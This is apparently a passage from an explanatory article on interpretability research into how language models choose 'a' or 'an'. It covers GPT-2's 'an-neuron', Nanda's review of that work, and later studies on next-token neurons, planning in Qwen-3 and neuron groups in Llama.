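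Neurons in Llama also work differently from those in GPT-2. Each has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two results, after passing one of them through an activation function, so its activation can be strongly negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows how misleading the weights of such a neuron can be, using one whose output weights match "again" in OLMo-7B, an open model with a similar design. Both sets of input weights point away from "again" and closely resemble each other, so the two results should usually have the same sign and give a positive activation. But on about 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of the activations were of a type that pushes against "again", and the strongest of these usually came before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" or "later". The neuron clearly promoted "again" only when both results were negative, which happened 17% of the time. The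 largest of those activations often came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once".

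## How the work was judged, and what later studies found

### Nanda's review

Nanda, who reviewed the original entry as judge of the hackathon, found the patching of single neurons convincing and surprising, but called the rest "weaker evidence and not very principled". For example, a close match between the residual stream and the neuron's input weights was to be expected, because the neuron was highly active on the prompt and its activation already measures that match.

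Nanda wanted to see several more things:

- a proper ablation;
- the neuron's activation across the prompt and across randomly chosen text;
- its direct effect on the logit of every token, calculated from the output weights;
- how much of its effect passes through later layers;
- what in the layer's input activates it;
- the same experiment on other models, which Nanda expected to be easy with TransformerLens.

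Nanda also asked how many things the team had tried and urged them to turn the entry into a blog post with a public notebook.

The published post met about half of these requests. It came with code, and Miller and Neo ran the neuron on 10 million tokens, well beyond the requested plot over some random text. Congruence is the direct effect that Nanda had described, taken before the final rescaling. They answered two more questions only in the comments, where they said that "a" and "an" were the first thing they had investigated and briefly described the neuron's inputs. They reported no measurement of what later layers do with the neuron's output. They also reported no ablation, so it is unclear how much GPT-2 Large depends on the neuron, and no results from other models, so the neuron could be a peculiarity of this one.

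Nanda also thought the entry undersold its result. Its summary used the phrase "encoding for an", which sounds like a neuron that fires on the word "an". A neuron that predicts the word is more interesting, and the post describes the neuron as doing that.

### Readers and later papers

The post has 143 points on LessWrong, the most of any post listed there under Apart Research. The next highest has 119, and Apart's own account of the hackathon's winners has 18. Points come from readers' votes, so they show that people liked the post but don't show whether anyone checked it.

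Gerstner and Schütze cite "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" as one of four examples of work on individual neurons in language models. They also summarise criticism of such work, including evidence that some interpretable directions in a network do not correspond to any single neuron.

The project is a good model for a first piece of interpretability research, whatever one thinks of studying single neurons. Its question was small enough to investigate in a weekend. GPT-2 is public, and so are three resources Nanda had made: TransformerLens, Neuroscope and pile-10k. Miller and Neo tested the neuron by intervening on it, watching it on ordinary text and reading its weights, so one test could reveal a mistake in another. They also shared their code and wrote "We don't know" about questions they couldn't answer. Nanda had offered to add a cleaned-up version to a page of good examples of TransformerLens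 use.

### What makes the neuron fire

The post explains the neuron's effects much better than what activates it. Miller and Neo looked briefly at its inputs and found that the match with its input weights built up only gradually from layer 16, which is partly why they did not investigate further. The match also rose sharply after the MLP of layer 31, but the neuron has already fired by then, and they attributed nearly all of this rise to the neuron's own output.

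The gradual rise from layer 16 is hard to interpret because some of it may be unrelated to apples. If the earlier layers establish that an indefinite article comes next, that alone could move the stream towards the vector for " an". Repeating the measurement on the lemon prompt would help, since only the difference between the two curves could come from the fruit.

Neo and colleagues took up the question of inputs in 2024, for many neurons at once. They coined the term "next-token neuron" for a neuron whose output weights match a token's vector and whose activation goes with predicting that token, and cited the an-neuron as an example. In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest congruence. For each neuron, they collected the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most. They then asked which attention heads were responsible, using

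head attribution score = head's output · neuron's input weights

The score is high when a head adds something to the residual stream that the neuron responds to. It measures only this direct effect, so it misses heads that affect the neuron through an intermediate MLP. Neo and colleagues called a head active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

Some heads were active for only one use of a word. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For the "number" neuron, one head responded to rankings ("debuted at number one") and another to identification ("mobile number"). A next-token neuron may therefore receive input from several heads, each responding to a different kind of context in which the same word is likely. If the an-neuron works like this, "apple tree" would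 be one of many contexts that can activate it.

These examples are among the clearest. To test the pattern more widely, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head is active, then use it to classify ten new prompts. They scored the explanations by averaging how often GPT-4 was right when it answered "active" and when it answered "inactive". The mean score was between 0.565 and 0.575, depending on how many prompts GPT-4 saw when writing the explanation. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the typical explanation was only slightly useful. GPT-4 did badly on heads that respond to a phrase the text has used before. Such heads would probably favour " a" in the apple prompt, because its second sentence repeats most of the first, which contains "picked a".

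Neo and colleagues also zeroed individual attention heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't. This difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, but the falls were small compared with the original probabilities. They suggested that other heads perform the same function or compensate when one is removed. The results are good evidence that the heads contribute, but they don't show that any one head is essential.

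### Whether other models have such neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), including Nanda as a senior author, partly answered his request for other models. They compared GPT-2 models that differed only in the random seed used for training, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that fired on the same text.

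They also examined output weights, as Miller and Neo had, and found three families of neurons in the later layers. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a related set, and partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary while lowering the rest. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the network until the very end, where suppression neurons are more common. The pattern was nearly the same in all five versions of GPT-2 Medium.

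The an-neuron fits the first family, and layer 31 of 36 is a plausible place for it. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in the Pythia models, which, unlike GPT-2, don't have tied embeddings, so neurons of this kind aren't a by-product of the tying. These findings don't show that another model has a neuron for " an" in particular.

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. They proposed that a model combines many prediction and suppression neurons, each somewhat unreliable, into a better-calibrated estimate. If so, neurons in the last four layers that suppress " an" could be correcting an overconfident prediction from the an-neuron.

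### Choosing the article before the noun appears

In the apple prompt, the word GPT-2 needs is already in the text, but often the model has to anticipate it. A commenter on Miller and Neo's post had suggested looking for neurons that become active two or three tokens before a word appears, as a kind of intent to use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found something similar in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models.

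They say that a model plans when its internal representation of a future word meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word later, and also to produce a context that suits it. Decoding the future word from a model's activations is not enough, because the model may not be using that information. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming would be about the simplest way to meet the second condition.

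Hanna and Ameisen's prompts described a profession or an object without naming it, as in "Someone who handles financial records is". A completed example, such as a sentence about a biologist, came before each description to show the model what kind of answer to give. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an", so a model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore measured recall separately for each article, which is the share of prompts calling for that article on which the model predicts it.

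All the models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". Of the five models whose internals the researchers traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, also had a recall above 0.8 for "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", and those with 4 and 8 billion were in between.

Not knowing the noun does not fully explain these failures. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the models generally named the intended word more than 60% of the time, although the article itself is a clue to the word. A parallel task on "is" and "are" gives stronger evidence. Small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they had the right number but did not use it to choose the verb.

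#### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace how the models choose. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input. It has many more units than the MLP but activates only a few at a time. These units are called features, and ideally each represents one concept.

On the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active in the 14-billion-parameter model at the word "is", before the model has produced the article or the noun. They activate other features that promote "accountant", and these activate features that Hanna and Ameisen labelled *say "a/an"*, which raise the score of the article. The accounting features appear simply to represent the word "accountant" and don't seem to be specific to planning.

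Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned noun. When a model had predicted the right article, setting these features to zero lowered that article's probability. When it had predicted the wrong one, multiplying them by five greatly raised the probability of the right article. Both effects appeared almost only on prompts that called for "an". Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from disturbing the model.

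The lack of any effect on "a" suggests that the models predict "a" by default and "an" only when something favors it. Miller and Neo had guessed the same about smaller models. In their logit lens graph, " a" stayed ahead until layer 31, which is consistent with that guess.

Most of the noun features' effect on the choice of article depends on features further along, such as the *say "a/an"* features. The accountant features could instead have raised "an" directly, by pointing towards its vector as the an-neuron's output weights do. Together with anything that raised both articles, this would be enough to make "an" win. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed. Zeroing the noun features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. When they boosted the noun features in the middle of unrelated children's stories,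 the models often used the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that producing "an" is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", which are unlikely to be stored as a unit. This is a fair argument for planning in general, but the model could still treat a common phrase like "an accountant" as one word.

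The mechanism is also less general than the English results might suggest. On a Spanish version of the task, choosing between "el" and "la", recall for the less common "la" never exceeded 0.6. Changing the noun features had little effect, mostly because the models had few of them. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had a similar problem in English. Many noun features were active when these models chose "an" correctly, and notably fewer when they failed, so they seem to have the mechanism but not to use it reliably.

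#### What this suggests about GPT-2

Hanna and Ameisen did not study GPT-2, so any comparison is an inference. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, which is between the sizes of the two Qwen models that always chose "a". It probably succeeds on the apple prompt because "apple" is already in the prompt for attention to pick up, whereas a model must work out "accountant" from a description. The models also differ in age and training data, so size may not be the only reason for the different results.

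If GPT-2 has a similar chain, the an-neuron would belong at its end, with the features that promote the article. But GPT-2 may not have such a chain. It could represent "apple" as the likely next noun and predict the article that fits it, or it could have learned that " an" becomes more likely once "apple" has appeared nearby. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" changes the prediction in either case, so Miller and Neo's patching can't distinguish the two.

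### Groups of neurons, and the word after "an"

Transcoders have to be trained for each model and only approximate its MLPs. Arora and colleagues avoided both problems by using ordinary neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Like Miller and Neo, they used the activations of hidden units. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which required circuits about 100 times as large and made neurons look worse than they are.

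*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and Imperial College London, also examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran ten million prompts without choosing a task in advance, recorded which neurons mattered most for each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered together. One group includes the six neurons mentioned earlier, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel sound after "an".

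After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, Llama's top prediction was "essential", but with the group removed it was "crucial". Finding a word to fit the article differs from the task Miller and Neo studied, but the two are related. A model that picks "an" without having planned a particular noun can still produce correct English if neurons like these then steer it towards a suitable word. Correct articles therefore don't prove that the model planned the noun.

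The researchers tested the six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The researchers then kept the six and removed all the other neurons in the same layers except four, which they call "always on" because they are important on so many kinds of text. With only these ten of the 86,016 neurons kept, the median divergence was 0.053.

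To see why removing any one of the six does almost no damage, the researchers tested every possible subset of them on 100 prompts, again removing the other neurons in those layers except for the four that are always on. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and 4.56 with none. The neuron in layer 14 was the most effective alone, reducing the divergence to 0.68, but the other five could almost completely make up for its loss. The researchers call this "redundant voting", in which several neurons contribute to the same outcome with unequal strength and can partly replace one another.
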